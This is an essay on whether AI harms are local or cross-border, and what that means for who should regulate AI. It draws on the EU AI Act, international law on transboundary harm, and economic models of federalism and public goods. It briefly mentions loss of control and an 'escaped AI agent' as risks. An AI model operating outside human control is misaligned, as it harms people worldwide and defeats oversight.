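# Separating local AI harms from cross-border ones in the design of regulation

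## Two kinds of harm and two kinds of rule

Artificial intelligence (AI) can hurt people in the country whose government allowed it and people in countries that had no say. A government can usually deal with the first kind of harm by changing its own law, but it has much less power over an activity that another government permits.

Suppose an employer buys software that sorts job applications, and the software ranks women below equally qualified men. This harms women who apply for jobs in the employer's country. That country's government allowed the software onto the market and could have kept it off without any other country's agreement, for example by requiring tests for bias before sale. If a neighboring country regulates hiring software more loosely, that is bad for applicants there but doesn't affect applicants at home.

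Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model, which can answer questions on almost any subject, and someone uses its advice to make a dangerous pathogen that causes an outbreak. The people hurt may live anywhere the disease reaches, and most of them probably live in countries whose governments had no part in the release. Even if one of those governments had banned the model, the ban would not have helped, because the pathogen was made in a laboratory elsewhere. The governments that could have stopped it were the one with authority over the company and the one of the country where the user worked.

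The harm from the hiring tool is a *contained harm*. It falls almost entirely on people in the jurisdiction that allows the AI to be used, and that jurisdiction can prevent it with its own rules. (A jurisdiction is a territory under one set of laws, so the European Union counts as one when it legislates for all its members.) The outbreak is a *spillover harm*. It falls on people in jurisdictions that did not allow the activity and cannot prevent it with their own rules alone. Both definitions need to be more precise, above all about how much of a contained harm can fall on people outside the jurisdiction.

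Economists would call both examples *externalities*, harms that an activity does to people who had no part in the decision to carry it out. Here those people are the rejected applicant, who did not choose the software, and the patient, who did not choose the model. In the first example, one government answers to both the employer and the applicant and can weigh their interests against each other. In the second, the government with power over the AI company does not answer to most of the people who fall ill. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that advanced AI may create negative *global* externalities. It adds that national regulation may fail even inside a country's own borders, because people can access AI products from abroad and because misuse and accidents have effects across borders.

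"Cross-border" is a looser term than "spillover". Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, counts an AI harm as cross-border if its impact, its scale or its chain of causes extends beyond one state's territory. This definition covers catastrophes that would overwhelm any single state, but also the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Grouping these makes sense for Tran, whose subject is compensation, because a victim who has to pursue a foreign company faces much the same legal difficulties whatever the size of the injury. It makes less sense for deciding who should write the rules. The mayor's reputation presumably suffered mostly in Australia, where people could use the chatbot, and Australia could in principle have set conditions on offering it there. A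 harm contained within one country does not become a spillover harm just because the developer is foreign.

Discussions of spillover often raise two dangers. *Weapons uplift* is the help that AI gives someone trying to build a weapon, beyond what they could get from, for instance, an internet search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *loss of control* as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report is a review of the evidence, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

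Experts disagree about how likely either danger is. On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Some experts argue that a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and that a chatbot does not remove those obstacles. This evidence is as of February 2026 and goes out of date quickly. Experts disagree even more about loss of control. Some find the scenarios implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Even someone who thinks a catastrophic loss of control is very unlikely can agree that national borders would do little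 to contain it if it happened.

### Products, models and the companies behind them

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, grew out of product-safety law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) describes the procedure that European law applies to products such as toys and lifts. The legislature first sets essential safety requirements. Before a product goes on sale, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that the product, its documentation and its maker's handling of risks meet those requirements. Sometimes an outside body does the checking. The maker may then put a "CE" mark on the product and sell it throughout the Union, and national market surveillance authorities monitor products once they are on sale.

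Product-safety law protects buyers, users and bystanders in the place of sale. If a lift fails in Lisbon, it hurts people in Lisbon. Product-safety law suits local harms like this well because whoever controls the market there also largely controls the danger.

The event that triggers most duties under the AI Act is *placing on the market*. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the Act's definitions, gives the meaning as the first making available of an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market. Price is irrelevant. A company that gives its model away has still placed it on the market, so long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. Nor does it matter for this definition where the company trained the model. (What the Union can do about a dangerous model that nobody ever offers there is a harder matter.)

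The Act puts its duties mainly on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The rejected applicant is neither, although the rules exist largely to protect people like her.

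Much of the law also depends on the difference between a *model* and a *system*. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The hiring tool is a system that does a job for a user in a setting a regulator can describe in advance. The danger in the pathogen example starts with a model. Its provider can put it inside a chatbot, and other companies can build it into a coding assistant, a medical adviser or a hiring tool. The Act calls such a model a *general-purpose AI model* if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can integrate it into a variety of other systems.

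Models like this fit badly into product-safety law. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the core of the Act assumes one party develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose, and that purpose determines how strictly the law treats the system. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose. Lawmakers ran into this problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT halfway through the drafting, and they wrote separate provisions for general-purpose AI.

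### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI by risk, which it defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The next category, *high-risk AI systems*, covers safety-relevant parts of regulated products and systems for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Their providers will have to manage risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus,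 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Lighter transparency duties require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to disclose deepfakes. Most other AI systems face no duties under the Act. The European Commission repeats an estimate, made when the Act was first proposed, that this group makes up 85% of all systems. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from these risk categories. Since August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to such models, has a significant impact on the Union market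 and can spread at scale. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

The Act's two kinds of rule separate systems with a known use from models without one. They can seem to match the two kinds of harm, because software that sorts CVs is one of the European Commission's own examples of a high-risk use, and help with a pathogen sounds like the sort of thing the systemic-risk duties are for. But the legislature did not write the words "contained" and "spillover", or anything equivalent, into the law. It defined systemic risk by a model's capabilities and by how far the effects can spread, with the Union market as the point of reference, so a risk could meet that definition and still hurt nobody outside the Union.

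### Why states have to choose

None of this would matter much if countries could easily agree on one set of rules for all AI. They can't, and Bengio and colleagues set out both what agreement would buy and what it would cost. Companies often deploy AI systems in countries other than the one where they built them, so harm may turn up far from its origin. Without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with four problems:

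- cross-border externalities, of which the outbreak is an example;
- regulatory arbitrage, where companies relocate to escape stricter rules;
- uneven capacity, since some governments have far fewer means of overseeing AI than others;
- incompatible national standards, which fragment markets and can make safety measures less effective.

Only the externalities are themselves spillover harms. A government may want common technical standards simply because they make trade easier, even where there is no danger to foreigners. Regulatory arbitrage is a mixed case, since a company that moves abroad to escape the rules may or may not still endanger people in the country it left.

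Coordination also has drawbacks. It constrains national sovereignty and can require long negotiations among countries that want different things. It also reduces experimentation, because if every country adopts the same rule for hiring software, nobody finds out whether a different rule would have worked better. And a common rule leaves each country less room to fit the law to its own institutions and culture. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and conclude that working out whether and where coordination is necessary, and in what form, remains an open challenge.

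An earlier paper, *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), tried to rank nine policy areas as candidates for international action, judging each by the same four considerations. It starts from the premise that cooperation takes significant resources and that many issues can do without it. It found strong benefits from international action on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for bias mitigation, data privacy, data provenance and the distribution of chips. Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the paper, was also a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the overlap between the two is unsurprising and they are not independent sources.

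The hiring tool needed bias mitigation, and evaluating a model's capabilities before release is an obvious precaution against the pathogen. Dennis and colleagues rank these two policy areas roughly as the distinction between contained and spillover harm would predict. This is encouraging but weak support, because their ranking combines all four considerations. A policy area can rank high because common standards would help trade, or because small states lack their own evaluators. Chip distribution's low rank weakens the support further, since advanced chips cross borders and help determine who can build the most capable models.

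The EU faces this choice too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the EU was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Negotiators would have to decide which harms the deal should cover and which to leave to each country, and they could plausibly decide by how far a harm reaches. Whether they should depends first on whether the distinction between local and cross-border harms holds in cases less clear than a biased hiring tool or a deadly pathogen. A second question is whether the AI Act already follows that distinction or draws its line between high-risk systems and systemic risk somewhere else.

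## What makes a harm contained or spilling

Three tests separate a contained harm from a spillover harm:

- *Location:* where are the victims?
- *Permission:* which jurisdiction allowed the act that caused the harm?
- *Prevention:* could the victims' own jurisdiction have prevented the harm with its own rules?

On all three tests, the harm from the biased hiring tool is contained and the AI-assisted outbreak is a spillover.

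Whether a harm is contained or spills over depends on more than location. Suppose a Japanese company designs a talking toy and sells it in Brazil, where it gives children dangerous advice. The harm is contained in Brazil, even though every victim is a foreigner from Japan's point of view, because Brazil allowed the sale and could have kept the toy out of its shops.

The toy also shows that the permission test needs care, because most AI harms follow from a series of acts, often in several countries. For example, one company trains a model, another builds it into a product, a shop sells the product and someone uses it. When applying the test, it helps to look for an act in the series that the victims' own government controls and whose prohibition would have prevented the harm. The sale in Brazil is such an act for the toy, but the outbreak has none, because both the release of the model and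 the laboratory work happened abroad. The victims' governments could still close their borders or stockpile vaccines, but they would be responding to a danger that already exists.

A government here counts as allowing whatever it does not forbid, so a government with no law on AI allows every model release on its territory. Making a pathogen is presumably a crime there, but the government still allowed the release of the model that made the crime easier.

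"Could have prevented" is the hardest part to apply. A small state may have full legal power to ban a faulty medical chatbot but no staff who can find the fault. Tran notes that governments vary widely in their ability to audit and monitor complex AI systems. It still seems best to call the harm contained, because the state mainly needs help with testing, which it can get without other countries changing their laws. The case is different if a ban would fail however competent the government was, for instance because the danger comes from people abroad.

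### The home share

Few contained harms fall completely on one jurisdiction's people. Someone in a neighboring country may apply for a job and meet the biased software too. It is therefore useful to measure containment by a *home share*, the fraction of the total expected harm that falls on the regulating jurisdiction's own people:

home share = expected harm to the jurisdiction's own people ÷ total expected harm to everyone

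Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If 3 of every 100 applicants harmed by the hiring tool live abroad, and all suffer equally, the home share is 97%. If a country has 80 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and an outbreak strikes all countries evenly, the home share is 1%.

General-purpose models complicate this because a single model can carry both kinds of risk. To use invented numbers, a model might be certain to do 10 units of ordinary harm, all at home, and also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe of 100,000 units, 1% of which would fall at home. The catastrophe adds 100 units of expected harm, 1 of them at home. The home share of expected harm is then 11 out of 110, or 10%, although the model will most likely never harm anyone abroad.

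If the catastrophe were ten times less likely, it would add only 10 units of expected harm, and the home share would rise to about half. This means two people who agree about how far every possible harm would travel can still disagree about whether the model's harm is mostly local, because they disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Experts do disagree about that, so any home share for a frontier model will be a rough guess. Estimating it also requires putting deaths, lost jobs and ruined reputations into the same units, which is hard.

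The home share depends on which jurisdiction regulates. If a French AI system hurts people in France and Germany equally, the home share is 50% for France and 100% for the European Union. Harms that spill over from one member into another are contained within the larger jurisdiction.

The home share measures how much of the danger a government would overlook if it cared only about its own people, which is why it affects a regulator's choices. A lot of harm can fall at home even when the home share is low, since 1% of the harm from a catastrophe can be far worse than 97% of the harm from a nuisance. A low home share also isn't enough to prove spillover without the prevention test. If Japan considered regulating how its companies design toys for Brazil, its home share would be close to zero, yet Brazil could protect its own children.

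### Four things that resemble spillover

Tran defines cross-border harm by its impact, scale and chain of causes. Only impact concerns where the victims are. Scale introduces severity, and chain of causes introduces supply chains. Severity and supply chains need to be kept separate from spillover, as do common-source harm and the movement of companies to countries with laxer rules.

**Severity.** A grave harm can still be contained. Suppose an AI system that controls a city's water-treatment plant gets a chemical dose wrong and poisons thousands of people. In a small country this could overwhelm the hospitals, the courts and the public budget, and Tran would plausibly count it as cross-border because of its scale. But the harm is contained, because all the victims live under the government that allowed the system to run the plant and could have required a human to check each dose. AI-written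 spam from a company abroad, by contrast, is a minor harm that crosses borders.

Tran also borrows Louis Pauly's way of sorting risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. A nuclear accident is a fairly simple risk with long effects, while a global financial crisis is complex and needs a fast response. This sorting is useful to insurers, who find it easier to price a harm when they can identify the victims and count the losses. But dividing up the rules depends on which government could have prevented the harm, and the sorting doesn't identify that.

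**Common-source harm** arises separately in many countries because all of them use the same faulty model or product. For example, employers in thirty countries might use hiring software built on one model that ranks women too low. Tran describes how an error in a base model spreads to the different applications that developers build on it, and through each later round of adaptation. The total harm may be enormous, but each government can protect its own applicants by banning the software or requiring a fix, whatever the others do. The countries still have a good reason to share test results, so that each doesn't have to discover the same fault for itself.

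Tran argues against treating a common-source harm as purely local. Flawed outputs from one country can end up in the data that developers elsewhere use to train new systems, so even a well-governed state remains exposed to other states' failures. This argument is weaker if a test of the finished product would reveal the flaw, because the importing country can then refuse the product. If no available test would reveal it, the country depends on how carefully foreign developers choose their data, and the harm becomes partly a spillover harm.

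In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and the chatbot gives people wrong information about their health. The local company's liability is relatively clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is also liable, which is a problem for a patient who wants compensation. The harm is still contained, even though the supply chain crosses borders, because the patients live in the country where the company offers the chatbot and their government could have required medical testing first.

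*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separates these two things when it explains why global AI rules are becoming more common. One reason it gives is that some uses of AI create cross-border externalities. The other is that companies develop AI through transnational processes, which call for regulation across borders even where the eventual harm is local. For example, a regulator checking the medical chatbot might need documents that only the American developer has.

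**Companies moving to laxer countries.** Regulatory arbitrage doesn't require spillover either. The article *AI regulation* sets out a deliberately simple model in three steps. A government decides whether to regulate technology companies for local conduct that it thinks harms its citizens. The companies adapt their products or try to evade the rules. The government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across jurisdictions. All the harm in this model is local. Suppose a company that sells biased credit scores moves its headquarters abroad and keeps selling to the same banks. The country it left can still forbid its banks to use the scores.

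When companies move to avoid regulation, they do more damage if the harm crosses borders. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that if one country alone regulates compute providers, which rent out the computing power needed to train AI models, the providers and their customers may move to places with lighter rules. This could happen even to a country with as much of the market as the United States. The providers' data centers are already spread widely, and customers can use them remotely. If a customer moves abroad to train hiring software, governments can still regulate the software wherever employers use it. If it moves to train a model that helps people make pathogens, the country it left faces the same danger but has lost its authority over the company.

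### The duty not to harm other states

International law dealt with cross-border harm long before AI. Under *customary* law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, a state must not let activities on its territory seriously harm other states. The classic case is *Trail Smelter*. Fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible. The harm counts as spilling under all three tests, because the victims were in the United States, Canada allowed the smelter to operate, and no American law could have kept the smoke out.

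The fullest general statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law and helps to develop it. Its articles apply to an activity under four conditions:

- international law does not prohibit the activity;
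- the activity takes place in a state's territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control;
- it involves a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state;
- the harm would come about through the activity's "physical consequences".

According to the commentary, the articles exclude activities that can cause harm only in the state where they take place. This is close to the line between spillover and contained harm, but there are two differences. One is that "significant" refers to the amount of harm abroad, while the home share is a proportion. If an industrial accident does 95% of its damage at home, the other 5% may still be significant harm to a neighbor. The Commission sets the level of "significant" above "detectable" and below "serious" or "substantial", and regards lesser effects between states as tolerable.

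The other difference is that the Commission's definition of transboundary harm contains no prevention test. Pollution creates little need for one, since a state can't stop incoming smoke by passing a law. The test matters much more for AI, because AI usually arrives as a product or service that a state could refuse.

The Commission counts both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm as risks that call for prevention. The feared AI-assisted pandemic fits the second description rather well. The words "physical consequences" are harder to apply to AI. The Commission added this limit to keep its subject manageable, and especially to exclude harm that one state's monetary or social policies cause to another state. According to the commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality.

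The Commission illustrates this with a stockpile of weapons. The risk of an accidental explosion counts because it comes from the weapons' explosive properties, but the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war does not, because storing them doesn't by itself lead to their use.

A model that can help someone make a pathogen is a lot like the stockpile. The model is software, and the outbreak happens only if a person decides to misuse it. On this reading, the articles don't cover weapons uplift, even though an outbreak is a physical harm. Loss of control is less clear. No human has to decide to misuse anything, so one could argue that the harm arises from the nature of the activity, but it would still be hard to show that the activity had the required physical quality. Political disinformation is further outside the articles, because both the activity and most of the harm are non-physical.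 If an AI system ran a chemical plant near a border, the articles would apply because of the chemicals.

The customary duty is older than the articles, and the Commission's choice to narrow its own subject doesn't necessarily narrow the custom. But the best-established versions of the duty concern environmental damage, so a lawyer who wanted to apply it to the release of an AI model would have to argue by analogy.

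If the duty did apply, it would require *due diligence*. The state where the activity takes place must make its best efforts to prevent significant harm or minimize the risk, but it need not guarantee success. It must also keep trying to identify which activities are risky. The Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government can't excuse itself by saying it never looked. An activity that seemed safe at first can fall under the duty later, if new scientific knowledge reveals a weakness in it. These rules would suit AI models, whose dangerous abilities may come to light only after release. States likely to be affected have a right to take part in managing the risk, but they cannot veto the activity.

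Two older disputes in the commentary show that due diligence can require a government to have adequate laws. In 1986, pollution from the Swiss company Sandoz entered the Rhine, and in the dispute with Germany the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. In the *Alabama* arbitration, the United States sought compensation for damage done by Confederate warships that British yards had built during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that a neutral state was obliged to change its laws when they were insufficient. A government that said its laws gave it no power over an AI developer could presumably get the same reply.

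The *Alabama* case resembles AI misuse more closely than the smelter case does, because the shipbuilders' customers did the damage. But the tribunal was ruling on the special duties of neutrals in wartime, so the case offers only limited support for a general duty to control what foreigners do with a country's exports.

The articles have little formal force. The International Law Commission's former special rapporteur recalls, in an introduction published by the United Nations, that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on the Commission's drafts.

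### Which areas of policy gain from international rules

Spillover is only one reason for states to make rules together. Dennis and colleagues judge policy areas by four factors, which largely match the distinctions above but do not include severity. Cross-border externalities are spillover, and arbitrage is the movement of companies to countries with laxer rules. Uneven capacity gives states a reason to tackle common-source harm together. Interoperability, or how well different countries' rules and standards fit together, matters most when a supply chain runs through several countries.

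The paper applies the factors to nine policy areas in the governance of data, computing power and models:

| Gain from international rules | Policy areas |
|---|---|
| Strong | Oversight of compute providers; content provenance; model evaluations; incident monitoring; risk management protocols |
| Lower or mixed | Data privacy; data provenance; chip distribution; bias mitigation |

The lower row includes both local and cross-border issues. Bias mitigation is a local issue, but chip distribution is not, because the dangers of the models that companies train on advanced chips extend beyond the buyer's country.

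The entries in the upper row are things regulators do, so it isn't a list of spillover harms either. An evaluator can test a model for bias against women or for knowledge of how to make a pathogen. An incident register can record a discriminatory credit score as well as an escaped AI agent. Evaluations and registers don't have a home share the way harms do, so this ranking doesn't show which harms need international rules.

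The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper by Dennis and colleagues, goes somewhat further in its summary, concluding that governance in the four lower areas should develop nationally or with less internationalisation. That seems reasonable for bias mitigation, but it is a weak inference for chips, because a low or mixed gain from joint rules doesn't show that a country can protect itself with its own. The Centre also gives economic reasons for cooperating, connecting arbitrage with "competitive positioning" and interoperability with "technological leadership".

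Not everyone puts privacy among the areas with less to gain from international regulation. *AI Governance Day*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), includes data privacy and cross-border data flows in a tentative list of things to regulate internationally, along with AI in warfare and human rights. The disagreement may arise because people have different privacy harms in mind. If a clinic feeds its patients' records into an AI system in its own country, the harm is contained. If the records have already gone to a company in a country with weak privacy law, the patients' government has little control over what happens to them next, though it could have restricted the transfer beforehand.

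More recent work has developed parts of this framework without settling which harms need common rules. *Position* (2026) expands on interoperability and calls for shared technical protocols like those of the International Organization for Standardization. It argues that without common standards, one country may class a system as low-risk and another may class it as high-risk, so companies repeat assessments and face barriers to selling abroad. This can happen even with a hiring tool whose harm is entirely contained. The paper also warns that common standards can entrench large companies and shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries, which suggests that countries should be wary of adopting them for convenience alone.

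Proposals for international agreements have a related problem because they mix local and cross-border risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, counts unreliable and biased systems among the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, along with chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. A treaty on all of these would cover harms that each country can deal with alone as well as harms that no country can.

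*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closest to proposing a tool for sorting local harms from cross-border ones. It calls for countries to agree on a common classification of AI risks, partly to better identify cross-border risks, and cites the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a precedent. However, that scale measures severity. It gives Chernobyl and Fukushima the same top rating, although Chernobyl's fallout spread over much of Europe and most of Fukushima's damage was in Japan. An AI version would need to separately measure how much of the harm falls abroad and whether the affected countries could have prevented it.

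## Why the difference bears on who should regulate

A government deciding whether to require a safety measure has to weigh the cost of the measure against the harm it prevents. If most of the people it would protect live abroad, the government may turn down a measure that is well worth its cost to the world as a whole. The argument for treating contained and spillover harms differently has four premises:

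1. Governments mainly count harm to their own people.
2. When a harm is contained, the costs and benefits of a rule fall in the same jurisdiction, so its government has good reason to weigh them sensibly.
3. When a harm spills over, part of the benefit of a rule goes to people abroad, so a government acting alone will tend to do too little.
4. Common rules have costs of their own, such as long negotiations and a poor fit with local conditions.

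If all four premises hold, each jurisdiction should make its own rules for contained harms, and jurisdictions should agree on common rules for spillover harms. Common rules bind several jurisdictions, for example through a treaty or a shared legislature. Only the fourth premise gives a reason not to make common rules for everything.

### Origins in economics and environmental law

The argument long predates modern AI and comes from *fiscal federalism*, the branch of economics that studies which level of government should do what. Olson (1969) named its basic rule in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*. *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* explains that, under this rule, the area that benefits from a policy should match the territory of the government that runs and pays for it. A city should pay for its own street lamps, and a nation for its army. If the benefits reach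 beyond the border, the government ignores what outsiders gain and provides too little.

The economist Wallace Oates proposed the *decentralisation theorem* in 1972. It compares two kinds of waste described in *Optimal fiscal federalism*. A central government provides the same thing everywhere, although different places want different things. Local governments can suit local wishes, but they ignore effects across their borders. When there are no such effects, local provision is better. Suppose one country wants a yearly audit of all hiring software, and another would rather spend the money on labor inspectors. A single rule would leave at least one country worse off, and neither benefits from audits in the other.

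In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) later applied this reasoning to pollution. He distinguished three cases by what determines Qᵢ, the environmental quality in place *i*. In the table, eᵢ is the emissions of place *i*, and E is the total emissions across all places.

| Case | What determines quality | Example | Who should set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Qᵢ = f(E) | Greenhouse gases | A central authority |
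| Local | Qᵢ = g(eᵢ) | Local drinking water | Each jurisdiction |
| Local with spillovers | Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) | Acid rain | Depends on the case |

In the global case, a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effects wherever someone emits it, although some places suffer more from them than others. An AI-assisted pandemic is roughly like this, since the harm to victims is much the same whichever country allowed the model's release. The biased hiring tool is close to the local case. Oates thought the mixed case was the most common in practice and the hardest to handle, because the right level of control differs from place to place.

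In 1996, the legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey brought the idea into environmental law as the *matching principle*, under which the size of the area a pollution source affects should determine which level of government deals with it. They used it mainly to argue that the US federal government should hand power back to the states, since much of the pollution it regulated was local. The principle can therefore count against common rules as well as for them. The EU's treaties contain a similar principle, *subsidiarity*. In the Maastricht version that Oates quotes, the Union should act only when member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves and the Union can do better because of the action's scale or effects.

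Esty objected in the *New York University Law Review* that this debate focuses on the wrong question, because how governments regulate generally matters much more than where. The objection is fair for AI, since if nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, putting an international body in charge won't produce one. But where regulation happens still limits what it can achieve, because even an excellent law in one country has no force over a laboratory in another.

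### When a government declines a worthwhile safeguard

A little algebra shows how much difference the home share makes. Let *c* be the cost of a safeguard, *B* the value of the expected harm it would prevent worldwide, and *s* the home share. Assume for now that the whole cost falls at home, and that the safeguard reduces harm at home and abroad in the same proportion. A government that counts only its own people adopts the safeguard if

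c < sB

while the world as a whole gains if

c < B

Any safeguard that costs more than sB but less than B is worth having, and the government will decline it.

Suppose a safeguard for an advanced AI model costs €50 million and would prevent €1 billion of expected harm, 2% of which would fall at home. The home benefit is €20 million, which is less than the cost, so a government that counts only home benefits would reject the safeguard, and the world would miss out on a net gain of €950 million. If 97% of the harm fell at home, as in the example of the hiring tool, the home benefit would be €970 million and the government would accept the safeguard. The government would then wrongly reject such a safeguard only if it cost between €970 million and €1 billion.

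The result also depends on who bears the cost. An AI company that sells its model worldwide may pass part of the cost of a safeguard on to foreign customers, or its foreign shareholders may absorb it. If 40% of the €50 million cost falls at home, the government compares a cost of €20 million with a benefit of €20 million and could decide either way. If less than 40% falls at home, it adopts the safeguard out of self-interest.

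The same effect can make a government too strict about a contained harm. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes a state whose polluting firms cannot move and have shareholders in other states. The state can set overly strict standards because its residents get the clean air and outsiders pay for it. A country that imports all its hiring software might similarly demand more testing than is worthwhile. The second premise therefore requires that the harm be contained and that the costs of preventing it fall mostly at home.

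### How countries' safety efforts add up

The formula considers one government at a time, but the benefit of a safeguard often depends on what other governments do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which separate efforts can combine into a *public good*, something that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it:

- *Sum:* the group gets the total of everyone's efforts.
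- *Weakest link:* the group gets only as much as its least careful member provides.
- *Best shot:* the group gets as much as its most successful member provides.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these categories with city walls. A city's defense may depend on the total work of the wall's builders or on the wall's lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter. The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of countries' efforts. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem.

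AI safety plausibly includes weakest-link, best-shot and summation problems. If several countries hold copies of a dangerous model, a thief needs to break into only the worst-guarded one, so keeping the model secret is a weakest-link problem. If one laboratory invents a reliable test for dangerous knowledge and publishes it, every country can use it, so inventing the test is a best-shot problem. Reducing the world's AI-written spam is a summation problem, because the total reduction is the sum of what each country achieves.

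Hirshleifer found that groups underprovide a public good less in the weakest-link case, where a single careless member spoils everything, than when efforts add up. They underprovide it most in the best-shot case. A member who slacks off in a weakest-link problem loses protection too, and can't rely on the others to make up for it.

Imagine twenty identical countries. If their efforts add up, a country that buys a safeguard pays the whole cost and gets a twentieth of the benefit. If everyone's safety depends on the least protected country, all twenty must pay before anyone is safer. Each then pays a twentieth of the total cost and gets a twentieth of the total benefit, so the safeguard is in each country's interest whenever it is in the world's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this reasoning in experiments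 where people contributed in turn. Free riding, or letting others pay, was least common under this weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts.

Real countries differ in ways that strongly affect the outcome. In Varian's model, each party has its own benefit from a system that works and its own cost of effort. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of safety for everyone, because nobody gains from exceeding it. Adding parties then makes the system less reliable, since each newcomer might have the lowest ratio.

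Varian also shows that different structures need different legal remedies. When efforts add up, fining the party that could prevent failure most cheaply works, as long as the fine equals the harm to the others. In the weakest-link case, making parties pay for all the damage they cause is generally not enough. The law has to set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Proposals for international minimum standards on AI would do something close to this. Varian was writing about computer systems, where a court can impose a fine. For most AI harms, no comparable court has authority over countries, so they would have to agree on the standard beforehand.

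#### One careless country among twenty

AI accidents don't fit any of Hirshleifer's three structures exactly. Suppose twenty countries develop powerful AI, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing an accident that harms the whole world. If the accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2.0%

Now suppose one country is careless and has a 10% chance, while the other nineteen stay at 0.1%. The chance becomes

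1 − (0.999¹⁹ × 0.9) ≈ 11.7%

Most of the danger now comes from the careless country. The chance of harm would fall only to 10% if the other nineteen gave up AI completely, but to 2.0% if the careless country met the others' standard.

This resembles a weakest-link problem, but every country adds to the danger because a failure in any one of them is enough to cause the harm. If only the riskiest country counted, the chance would be 0.1% in the first case and 10% in the second. Small chances roughly add up, so twenty countries at 0.1% each make a total of about 2%.

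This makes cooperation harder, because a country that reduces its own risk pays the full cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit, just as it would if safety depended on the sum of all countries' efforts. Hirshleifer's reassuring result about weakest links therefore doesn't apply here. The worst performer can account for most of the total risk, but it has an incentive to let others pay, as every other country does.

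*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) examines another structure close to the weakest link, which it calls "weaker-link", where the lowest effort matters most but higher efforts still help. It shows that countries can design institutions that leave members better off and that members have no reason to abandon. This is encouraging, but the model starts with identical countries, and the difficulty in the example above comes from one country that is very different from the rest.

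The figures also depend on the accidents being independent. If all twenty countries relied on the same faulty safety method, their accidents would tend to happen in the same years, so fewer years would have any accident but more would have several.

### Do governments really ignore harm abroad?

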